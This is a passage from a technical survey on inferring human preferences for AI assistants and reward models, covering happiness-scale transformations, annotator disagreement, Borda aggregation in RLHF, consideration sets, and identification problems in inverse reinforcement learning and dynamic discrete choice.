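More generally, exp(*c*H) reverses the ranking once *c* exceeds twice the difference in means divided by the difference in variances. Here that threshold is 0.51, which is a mild distortion. At that value, group B's average of exp(*c*H) is at the 58th percentile of its own distribution, while average income in the United States is at about the 74th percentile of incomes. If the variances were equal, group A's distribution would be group B's moved upwards, and no increasing transformation could reverse the ranking. But a statistical test can't establish that the variances are exactly equal.

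In an empirical appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018), Bond and Lang applied this argument to nine prominent findings and rejected equal variances in every case. One finding was the Easterlin paradox, that Americans have not become happier as the country has grown richer. If happiness is normally distributed, its average falls slightly as income per head rises, and its spread falls too. A scale that stretches differences among the unhappy removes the negative relation at *c* = −0.68, but the relation becomes positive and statistically significant at the 5% level only at *c* = −2.25. Bond and Lang also found that groups seem to use the answer categories differently. With three categories, the data can't show whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

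One reply is to compare medians. An increasing transformation never changes who is in the middle, so the ranking of medians is the same on every scale. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, pointed out that Bond and Lang's estimates, which let the variance differ, support all nine findings as statements about medians, because the mean and median of a normal distribution are the same. They also developed a practical way to compute Lee's 1992 extension of maximum score to ordered answers, and used it to show that the Easterlin paradox holds for the United States without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Their argument is sound, but it replaces a question about averages with one about medians. Group A in the example has the higher median on every scale, but someone who wants to know which group has more happiness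 in total still needs the averages. Comparing medians also doesn't help if the two groups use the categories differently.

Other researchers accept that reversals are possible and ask whether they are plausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argued that people use the scales in a roughly linear way. They showed that a reversal requires the variable under study to have different effects at different levels of happiness, and found reversals impossible or implausible for many demographic variables in German data.

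In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran the most extensive test. They measured how far a scale departs from equal steps, used experiments to find out how large a departure is plausible, and reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. About 25% of the results changed sign under some plausible transformation, and about 60% did if any increasing transformation was allowed. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. For example, the income that would compensate for unemployment varied substantially even under plausible transformations. This is the result that matters for an assistant, because the value of an hour is also a rate of exchange between two goods.

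*Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) argues that ordinary regressions can still identify a weighted average of a variable's causal effects on happiness, even though they can't rank groups by average happiness. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) propose using response times to supply the missing information about the distribution.

### Disagreement or error

When many people compare the same two chatbot responses and 60% favour response A, the other 40% may have made mistakes or may prefer B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous two-way answers identify the overall balance but not how much of the disagreement is lasting. Some annotators may also have no preference, which a forced choice hides.

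Asking the same people again would help separate random error from lasting disagreement. If everyone picks A with probability 0.6 each time, two answers from one person will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, the two answers will always match. The covariance between people's first and second answers measures the lasting disagreement if their errors are independent. People who remember and repeat their first answer would seem more decided than they are. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference between A and B.

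Methods that estimate each annotator's reliability have to assume, explicitly or not, whether disagreement reflects error or different preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true answer and infers from the disagreements who tends to miss it, so an annotator who consistently holds a minority view could look unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes to score annotators partly on whether they agree with themselves when the same question comes up later, in different words or with the options in a different order, a test that the same annotator would pass. A single score per annotator may still be too crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that one β per annotator stays fixed across contexts, yet a nurse may be a good judge of medical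 answers and a poor judge of legal ones.

Even when annotators make no errors, groups with different preferences can produce the same pairwise answers. If half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons do not identify the mix of annotator types, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

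### Pooled feedback and the Borda count

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit one reward function to many people's comparisons and then train a language model to score highly on it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what this reward function represents when the comparisons depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. Examples include the annotator's identity and a passing mood or error.

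If a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally common, its rewards provably rank the options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another option. Fitting the model adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. An option's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the options that win more often end up with higher rewards.

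Pooling people's comparisons can give a result that differs from both average utility and the majority's view. Suppose a company pools comparisons of three tickets from two groups of customers, all of whom choose without error. The third ticket is for the same direct flight as the second, but costs $5 more.

| Ticket | Value to 60% of customers | Value to 40% of customers | Average value | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
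|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight with a stop | $30 | $0 | $18 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Direct flight | $5 | $15 | $9 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Direct flight, $5 dearer | $0 | $10 | $4 | 20% | 0 |

The cheap flight has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the direct flight gets the highest reward, because everyone prefers it to the third option, a more expensive ticket for the same direct flight. Without that third ticket, the cheap flight would come first. The larger group could also put the cheap flight first by falsely claiming to prefer the more expensive direct ticket to the less expensive one. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport whenever a Borda count aggregates their answers.

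A better algorithm can't solve the problem with the same data. If the smaller group valued the direct flight at $100 and the more expensive ticket at $95, every comparison would have the same result as before, but the direct flight would have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also found that the fitted reward does rank the options by average utility if the hidden context adds noise that is independent across options, with the same distribution for each and enough variation around zero. Temporary errors may come close to meeting these conditions, but lasting differences between groups usually don't.

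They propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, the standard reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one 25% of the time. A version that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The improvement came from this cautious scoring, since the same model without it preferred the harmful response 32% of the time. Such caution makes sense when a low score may mean harm. In other cases, it could let any minority that dislikes a response block it.

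### How much average utility is lost

The customers in that example never err, so their choices don't show how much they care. Noise can help reveal this, because someone who picks B over A only 55% of the time probably cares less about the difference than an equally noisy person who picks it 95% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this helps. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for all users. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves.

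With many answers from each user, a method could recover everyone's utilities and achieve a distortion of 1, which means no loss. With one answer per user and many options, they proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. For β = 5 this is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population like one in which about 5% of users have utility 1 for a special option and 0 for everything else, while the other 95% have utility 0 for the special option and 0.02 for everything else. With β = 5, a user in the minority picks the special option over another 99.3% of the time, and a user in the majority picks the other option 52.5% of the time. The minority's preference is fifty times as strong, but it moves the choice probability only about twenty times as far from 50%, because the logit curve flattens out. The majority is also about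 twenty times as large, so every comparison splits 50–50. The data therefore don't distinguish the special option from the others, even though it provides 2.5 times as much average utility as any of them.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If training can move the model to any response, the distortion can reach roughly β when β is large, and is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 for β = 5. In practice, developers limit how far training can move the model from its original behaviour, and the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. A single reward function can't fit all the comparisons of a divided population, so it fits the common ones more closely than the rare ones, and the limit may leave the model with only options that people rarely compared. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than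 half the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method always achieves the lowest possible guarantee on distortion.

They add that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits the same kind of model to its users' votes, so the top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than another on the list. These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility any actual system loses. But the analysis also assumes that everyone has the same β, which makes preferences easier to infer. If β varied, users who pick an option 99% of the time might care a great deal about it or might just be careful.

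### A different rationality parameter for each answer

The amount of noise can also vary between one person's answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison, according to how likely the chosen response is to reflect a cognitive bias. A language model acts as the judge and estimates this probability, D. The formula is

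β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − D))),

where θ is the threshold at which β is one half and *k* controls how sharply it changes. In their larger experiment they used *k* = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. In effect, the reward model learns from the answers that the judge trusts and nearly ignores the rest.

The researchers used two collections of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. One has 205 questions and the other about 29,000 after exclusions. They turned each question into a choice between a correct response and a biased one. They then simulated biased feedback, without human annotators, by marking the biased response as preferred in three out of four comparisons.

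On the larger collection, a language model trained with the variable β gave the correct response 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and under 2% after training with β fixed at 1. Other fixed values of β did no better, and neither did random ones. The logit would predict this, because when three out of four comparisons favour the biased response, that response gets the higher reward at any fixed positive β, and changing β only changes the size of the gap. On the smaller collection, the model trained with the variable β was correct 49% of the time, compared with about 10% with a fixed β. But the test set had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

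The method's accuracy depends on how well the judge identifies each type of bias. For types the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The judge for the larger collection also needed 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct cases where it consistently mistook the biased response for the unbiased one.

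A low β does not accurately describe these simulated annotators either. With any positive β, the Boltzmann model implies that people choose the better response more than half the time, but these annotators chose it a quarter of the time. The method works because the judge has information about which response is right that the comparisons alone could not provide. Relying on the judge is defensible for the gambler's fallacy, where there is a correct answer, but on a matter of taste, a judge that disagreed with an annotator could dismiss a real preference as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, and say they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally.

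## Options the person never considered

Even an assistant that knew exactly how noisy its user's choices were could misread them if it didn't know which flights she had looked at. She may have passed over a flight because she disliked it or because she never noticed it. Marketing researchers call the options a person weighs her consideration set. Her preferences should be inferred from her choices within this set, which can be much smaller than the set of available options.

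Suppose a user sees the same three flights every week and books the cheap one 50% of the time, the mid-priced one 30% and the expensive one 20%. Suppose also that her preferences never change, and that she always books the best flight she notices. Two opposite rankings then fit her orders exactly, if her chance of noticing each flight doesn't depend on whether she notices the others:

| Her ranking, best first | Notices the cheap flight | Notices the mid-priced flight | Notices the expensive flight |
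|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, mid-priced, expensive | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Expensive, mid-priced, cheap | 100% | 37.5% | 20% |

If she likes the cheap flight best, she books it whenever she notices it, which is half the time. She books the mid-priced flight when she misses the cheap one but notices the mid-priced one, which happens 30% of the time if she notices it in 60% of those cases (0.5 × 0.6). She books the expensive flight the other 20% of the time. If she likes the expensive flight best, she could notice and book it 20% of the time, book the mid-priced flight 30% of the time by noticing it in 37.5% of the other cases (0.8 × 0.375), and book the cheap flight the other 50%. The other four rankings also fit, with suitable patterns of attention. More weeks of the same orders would not rule out any of the six rankings, although an assistant booking for her should pick the cheap flight under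 the first ranking and the expensive flight under the second.

### What changes when an option disappears

One approach is to observe what happens when an option becomes unavailable. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. This holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, because deleting a result from the second page doesn't change the first. It also holds for someone who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting, unless she learns something from the list of options itself.

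Under this assumption, some apparently irrational choices reveal preferences. Suppose the user books the morning flight when morning, noon and evening flights are available. On a day when the noon flight has sold out, she books the evening flight, although the morning flight still has seats. If she hadn't noticed the noon flight before, its selling out wouldn't have changed her choice. So she had noticed it and still booked the morning flight, which means she prefers the morning flight to the noon one.

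We may be unable to tell how a traveller ranks the evening flight. Suppose she books the morning flight when the evening one is sold out, the noon flight when the morning one is sold out, and the evening flight when the noon one is sold out. The evening flight could be her favourite, if she overlooks it whenever there is a noon flight. It could also be her least favourite, if she overlooks the morning flight whenever there is no noon flight.

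The method can contradict a rule that looks safer, which Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 for judging people's welfare without any model of how they choose. By this rule, flour is better for a shopper than rice if she sometimes buys flour when rice is in stock but never buys rice when flour is in stock. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper likes honey best, then rice, then tea, then flour, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop always puts flour and tea there if it has them. Rice comes in a big box that can't share an aisle with flour, and honey goes there only if there is space left.

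With everything in stock, she buys tea. When the flour sells out, rice takes its place and she buys it. When the tea sells out too, honey takes its place and she buys it. Removing the flour changed her purchase from tea to rice, so she prefers tea to flour. Removing the tea changed it from rice to honey, so she prefers rice to tea. She must therefore prefer rice to flour, which is correct. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion instead ranks flour above rice, because she never buys rice when flour is in stock.

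The method reveals least about people whose choices are perfectly consistent. If removing an unchosen flight never changes which flight a user books, she may have a stable ranking of all the flights, or she may notice only the one she books. The method also assumes that choices contain no noise, so an assistant would need to see the same change in booking many times before relying on it.

### A minimum number of options

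Choices are much more informative about preferences if people always consider at least two options. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that choice sets have some minimum size. It allows the options people consider to depend in any way on their preferences. For example, cautious people might never look at risky options.

If every customer notices at least two of the three flights, nobody books her least favourite, because she has always noticed a better one. So if 50% of customers book the cheap flight, at most 50% can like it least. The assumption also rules out both rankings in the table above, since a user with a fixed ranking would never book the flight at the bottom of it. In general, a person who considers at least *k* of *n* options picks one of her *n* − *k* + 1 favourites. The share of people who choose an option from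 a given group therefore can't exceed the share who have at least one of these favourites in that group. There is one such inequality for every group of options in every situation, and together they define the identified set.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to 111,890 households that bought car collision insurance from an American company between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a claim it would pay itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. They assumed that every household considered at least three of the five. They expressed aversion to risk as the amount a household would pay, beyond the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. For comparison, they also tried two stronger assumptions about attention:

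| Deductibles a household considered | Amount for average risk aversion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Any three or more | $62 to $307 |
| A random set, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| Each deductible with its own probability, regardless of the household's aversion to risk | $211 to $216 |

The stronger assumptions give far more precise answers, but those answers contradict each other. The data also reject the assumption that all sets of the same size are equally likely. Under the weakest assumption, the data are consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

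If the number of deductibles a household considers is unrelated to its aversion to risk, at least 76% of households must have overlooked some of them. The clearest sign is that 15.2% chose the $200 deductible, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. For every household, moving from $100 to $200 saved the same amount in premiums as moving from $200 to $250. If each move saves $10, a household indifferent to risk gains from the first when its chance of a claim is below 10%, because the move adds $100 to the cost of a claim. The second adds only $50, so it is worthwhile when the chance is below 20%. Any household that gains from the first move therefore gains from the second too, and none of these households should choose $200. The same is true of nearly every household at any plausible level of risk aversion. A logit or probit in which everyone considers all five deductibles can't produce these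 choices.

These bounds assume that households choose without error among the deductibles they consider. Barseghyan and colleagues also added logit noise. When its standard deviation was 10% of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the bounds on average risk aversion hardly changed. At 50%, the data were consistent with every household being indifferent to risk. Not knowing which deductibles households consider therefore widens the bounds much more when the noise is also large.

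### Unequal responses to price

Analysts can learn more if attention responds to prices. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) starts from a symmetry in the random utility model. If everyone considers two flights, a small rise in the first flight's fare sends as many customers to the second as an equal rise in the second flight's fare sends to the first, because the people who switch in both cases are those close to indifference. The symmetry doesn't require logit noise, but it does require that a dollar matter equally whichever fare it is added to.

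Inattention can break this symmetry. Suppose an assistant rebooks each user's usual flight unless she looks at the one alternative, and a higher fare for the usual flight prompts more users to look. Let *m* be the share who look and *q* the share of those who then choose the alternative. The alternative's share of all bookings is then *mq*. The usual fare affects both *m* and *q*, but the alternative's fare affects only *q*. When the usual fare rises slightly, the alternative gains bookings, and when the alternative's fare rises by the same amount, the usual flight gains bookings. By symmetry, the parts of these two gains that come through *q* are equal. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves the change in *m* multiplied by *q*, and dividing this by *mq* gives the proportional change in the share who look.

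Suppose the alternative has 20% of bookings. Adding $10 to the usual fare moves 5% of all users to the alternative, but adding $10 to the alternative's fare moves only 3% the other way. The difference, two percentage points, is a tenth of the alternative's 20% share, so the higher usual fare has raised the number of users who look at the alternative by about a tenth.

Estimating how many users look at the alternative requires another assumption. An analyst could assume that everyone would look if the usual flight became expensive enough, and work backwards from there. Or the analyst could assume that attention follows a logit formula, in which case observing two different fares for the usual flight is enough. If 40% of users look and 20% of all users book the alternative, then half of those who look prefer it.

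The method can mistake other asymmetries for inattention, for instance if an extra dollar bothers people more on one flight than on another. It also assumes that the unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to those on preferences. It can't detect inattention that doesn't depend on the options' features. For example, users who never open the second page of results, whatever the fares, create no asymmetry. With enough options, though, the model implies more restrictions than are needed to estimate it, and an analyst can test them.

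Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tried the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods from the university bookstore. Expensive goods appeared in the subsets more often. A logit that assumed the students had seen all ten goods estimated that an extra dollar lowered utility by 0.054, in units of the noise. A logit that used the actual subsets estimated 0.173. Their method, which didn't use the actual subsets, estimated 0.157 or 0.196, depending on the estimation technique. They generated the subsets with the same formula that the method assumes, so the experiment tests whether the method can handle real preferences, but not whether real attention follows the formula.

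Anyone who chooses on other people's behalf needs to know whether those people like their current option or just haven't looked further. More than 90% of people with Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance, tend to stick with their current plans. One proposal is to move them automatically to cheaper plans and let them opt out. If they stay because getting used to a new plan is hard, they will opt out and the policy will achieve nothing. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a high degree of inattention, but also real difficulty in changing plans. By their estimates, moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

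### When a robot assumes the wrong options

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and she never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), an early attempt to work out which mistakes about the choice set do the most harm.

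The experiments simulated people and robots in four small grid worlds, where routes to a goal could cross lava. The person demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The robot then used Boltzmann rationality to infer how she felt about lava and longer routes, once with her actual choice set and once with a wrong one. Regret measures how much worse the robot did, by her true reward function, when it used the wrong set.

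| Did the person have the best route in her choice set? | The robot's mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options she didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

Most mistakes made no difference to the robot's behaviour, and the median regret was zero for every type of mistake. Some helped by making the robot more confident of the right answer. When the person could show the best route, leaving options out and adding them had exactly opposite effects. This is because swapping the options she chose from with the options the robot assumed she had turns one mistake into the other, and she demonstrates the same route either way.

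The severe failures, with regret as high as 24.7, came when the person's demonstration was the worst route in the robot's assumed set. In one case, she could choose only between two poor routes and showed the one with slightly less lava. The robot left out the other route and assumed she could have taken shorter ones with less lava. It concluded she wanted a long route with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth. This can't happen if the robot only adds options, because its set still contains the route she rejected.

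Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a large choice set. That makes the worst mistake less likely, but it makes the mistake in the peanuts example more likely, where the robot adds a better option that the person never considered. In a fifth grid world, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that she could also have stopped short of it to avoid the lava. That mistake produced a regret of 0.666. Since the other choice sets were random and the worlds very simple, the order of the mistakes is more informative than the exact figures.

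For language models, the problem depends on the kind of feedback. Developers know the choice set when an annotator compares two responses, because she sees both. They don't know which alternatives an expert considered when she wrote an example answer. If they infer a reward function from her answer with the Boltzmann formula, they treat it as a choice from every response the model could have given, most of which she never considered. Zeng and colleagues identify this assumption of complete information about the options as a limitation of learning rewards from demonstrations.

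### Requests that users don't know they can make

Commands have the same problem as demonstrations, because users choose among the requests they can think of. Someone who tells a booking assistant to "take the cheaper flight" may not know that it can also book trains. Her command is evidence about the two flights, but not about whether she would rather fly than take the train. (The other words she could have used form a further hidden choice set.)

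What she doesn't ask for can mislead an assistant even more. Suppose the assistant can watch fares after a booking and rebook if they fall, and it starts with a 50% chance that a user wants this. A user who knows about the service and wants it asks for it on 80% of her trips, independently each time, and one who doesn't want it never asks. This user has taken ten trips without asking. If the assistant assumes that she knows about the service, the chance that she wants it falls to about one in ten million. But if only one user in ten knows about it, whether or not they want it, the chance is still 47%. Further trips would hardly lower it, because a user who doesn't know about the service won't ask for it even if she would want it.

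If the assistant tells her about the service, her silence becomes evidence that she doesn't want it. If she still doesn't ask for it on the next trip, the chance that she wants it falls to about 15%.

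## Choices made in sequence

People often choose with later occasions in mind. Suppose a user travels regularly and always chooses between two equally long flights, one of which costs $10 more. Booking the more expensive flight gives her status with that airline on her next trip, and status lets her use an airport lounge whichever flight she takes. She books the more expensive flight 69% of the time, whether or not she currently has status. She may like the airline, or she may be paying extra to use the lounge next time. An assistant that doesn't know which can't tell what she would want if the airline abolished status.

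### States, rewards and the discount factor

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the user has status or she doesn't), the actions available in each state (the two flights), a reward r(s,a) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state *s'*. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next occasion counts relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 per trip, a lounge visit worth $20 on the next trip is worth $18 today.

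The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + δE[V(s')].

Here V(s) is the total value the person can expect from state *s* onwards. If she always took the best action, V(s) would be the largest Q(s,a), and she would take the same action every time she was in that state. People don't behave like this, so the model needs noise.

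### Two routes to the same formula

Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice. John Rust developed it in 1987 to study when a bus operator replaces an engine. It is a random utility model in which the person sees new random terms in each period and long-run values take the place of immediate ones. If the terms are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero, and rewards are in units that make β equal to 1, the choice probabilities are again logit:

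P(a in s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')).

The sum runs over all the actions available in *s*. Before she sees the random terms, the value she expects from her best action is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a')).

This is the "soft" Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation with a smooth function that is always somewhat larger.

Machine learning researchers reached the same equations through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Many policies can reproduce the average features of the demonstrated behaviour, such as the distance driven. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy (the most random). They used this method to model taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

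Maximising entropy in this way is equivalent to giving the person a bonus for randomness. In each state she chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a)Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) ln q(a).

At the maximum, Q(s,a) − ln q(a) is the same for every action, so q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), which is the logit formula. Substituting these probabilities back gives ln Σ exp(Q(s,a')), the same V(s) as before. The two models therefore imply the same distribution of states and actions for any given reward function and discount factor, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. This means that no record of behaviour could distinguish them.

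They still interpret the noise differently. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of her own choices. In Rust's model, as in McFadden's, the noise stands for reasons that the analyst can't see, and the person knows she will have such reasons in future too. If two flights are equally good on average and β is 0.1 per dollar, having both available is worth $6.93 more to her than having one, because she can take whichever suits her on the day. Someone whose noise consists of mistakes gets no such benefit from the second flight. An early Bayesian method, published by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, treats noise as error. It uses the logit formula for choices but computes long-run values as if the person would always choose the best action later.

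### What behaviour leaves open

The assistant can't recover its user's rewards even if it knows that the noise is logit with β at 0.1 per dollar, that δ is 0.9 and how the airline awards status, and even if she plans correctly apart from the noise.

Her choices reveal only differences in long-run value. The odds of 69 to 31 show that the more expensive flight is worth $8 more to her than the cheap one in both states, but not how much of the $8 comes from the flight itself and how much from what follows it. The odds also don't show whether she is better off with status than without it, since she never chooses between the two states directly.

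The assistant has two choice probabilities, one for each state, and four unknown rewards. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) explains that, in general, a model with A actions and X states has AX rewards but only (A − 1)X independent choice probabilities, so each state always has one more reward than it has independent choice probabilities.

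One can write down all the rewards that fit. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + δE[h(s')] − h(s).

Andrew Ng and colleagues studied this change in 1999 under the name "reward shaping". The new rewards lower the value of being in each state by h(s). They also lower the long-run value of every action in that state by h(s), because the terms in h(s') cancel. The choice probabilities don't change, since every action loses the same amount. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that when the noise distribution, the transitions and the discount factor are known, two reward functions produce the same behaviour essentially only if they differ by a change of this kind.

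For the traveller, two explanations of this kind are:

| State and flight | Reward if she wants the lounge | Reward if she likes the airline |
|---|---|---|
| No status, cheap flight | $0 | $0 |
| No status, dearer flight | −$10 | $8 |
| Status, cheap flight | $20 | $0 |
| Status, dearer flight | $10 | $8 |

In the first explanation, she gets $20 from the lounge whenever she has status and nothing from the airline itself. The more expensive flight costs her an extra $10 now but brings a lounge visit worth $18 in today's terms, so it comes out $8 ahead. In the second, the lounge is worth nothing to her, but she gets $18 more enjoyment from the airline's flight than from the other, which again leaves $8 after the higher fare. Setting h to $20 for status and zero otherwise converts the first column of rewards into the second. For example, the last entry becomes 10 + 18 − 20 = 8.

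Both explanations predict that she books the more expensive flight 69% of the time. If the airline abolishes status, a user who wanted the lounge gets nothing for the extra $10 and books that flight 27% of the time, while a user who likes the airline still books it 69% of the time. An assistant that had settled on the wrong explanation would then start booking the wrong flight, even though its earlier predictions had been accurate.

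A perfect fit is easy to achieve. Rawat and Rust note that one can set the reward for each choice to the logarithm of its observed probability. Every state then has a value of zero, so the person appears to have no reason to think ahead, and the model reproduces her behaviour exactly.

This artificial reward still correctly measures how much better one policy is than another in the observed environment, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Along any sequence of trips, the h terms cancel except for the starting state's, which is the same for both policies. Suppose the traveller starts without status. If she wants the lounge, always booking the dearer flight costs her $10 on the first trip and gains her $10 on every later one, for a discounted total of $80. If she likes the airline, she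 gains $8 on every trip, which also comes to $80. Always booking the cheap flight is worth nothing in either case. The assistant can therefore recommend always booking the dearer flight without knowing why she prefers it, as long as the status scheme stays the same.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually obtain a single answer by choosing an anchor action, whose reward they treat as known in every state. This supplies exactly the one missing number per state. Suppose the assistant assumes that the cheap flight is always worth $0. Kang sets out how the rest follows. If the anchor's reward is zero, the soft Bellman equation gives

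V(s) = δE[V(s')] − ln P(anchor in s),

where s' is the state that follows the anchor action. The user books the cheap flight 31% of the time in both states, and −ln 0.31 is 1.17 units of noise, or $11.71. The cheap flight always leads to no status, so V(no status) = 0.9 × V(no status) + 11.71, which makes it $117.10. The value of having status comes out the same. The dearer flight's $8 advantage must then come entirely from the flight itself, and the assistant concludes that she likes the airline.

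That conclusion came from the choice of anchor. A user with status can visit the lounge even when she takes the cheap flight, so setting the cheap flight's reward to $0 in both states amounts to assuming that the lounge is worthless. If the assistant had set that reward to $0 without status and $20 with status, it would have concluded that she wants the lounge, and the fit would have been just as good.

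Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because a model with an anchor can still represent any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions in a new environment. Their description is better for anyone who wants to know the person's preferences or predict how she would react to changed circumstances. Setting the value of a reference option to zero is harmless in a single choice, where the person can't choose which state she is in, but in a sequence her actions affect which state comes next, so she also cares about the differences between states.

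Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, derived the precise conditions. If the transitions change, an anchor with the same reward in every state generally gives wrong predictions unless the action's true reward is also the same in every state. That may not hold even in the bus example. Rust assumed that replacing an engine cost the same at any mileage, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that the cost may depend on the old engine's resale value, and therefore on its mileage.

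Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialised fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, so a reward of zero is at least plausible.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn h from the data along with the reward. Its developers tested it by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot trained with the learned reward developed a new crawling gait, while one trained by a rival imitation method failed completely. But Kang shows that the method's theoretical guarantee requires rewards that depend only on the state, transitions without randomness, sufficient connections between states, and training that reaches an exact optimum. The traveller's case violates the first condition, since what she pays depends on the flight she books.

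### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An assistant may not need the rewards themselves if it only has to predict what its user would do after a particular change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which of these predictions are identified even though the rewards are not. For the traveller, some are and some aren't:

| Change | Books the dearer flight if she wants the lounge | Books it if she likes the airline |
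|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 69% |
| The dearer flight costs another $10 | 45% | 45% |
| The dearer flight earns status only half the time | 48% | 69% |
| The airline abolishes status | 27% | 69% |

Adding a known amount to a reward leaves the h terms unchanged, so they still cancel. Varying the fare therefore can't separate the two explanations, although it was very informative about one-off choices. Removing an action doesn't separate them either, if the remaining actions lead to the same states as before. If the transitions change, the rewards still contain δE[h(s')] calculated from the old transitions, and the terms no longer cancel. The assistant would therefore have to see the user's choices under a different status scheme, which would change the transitions.

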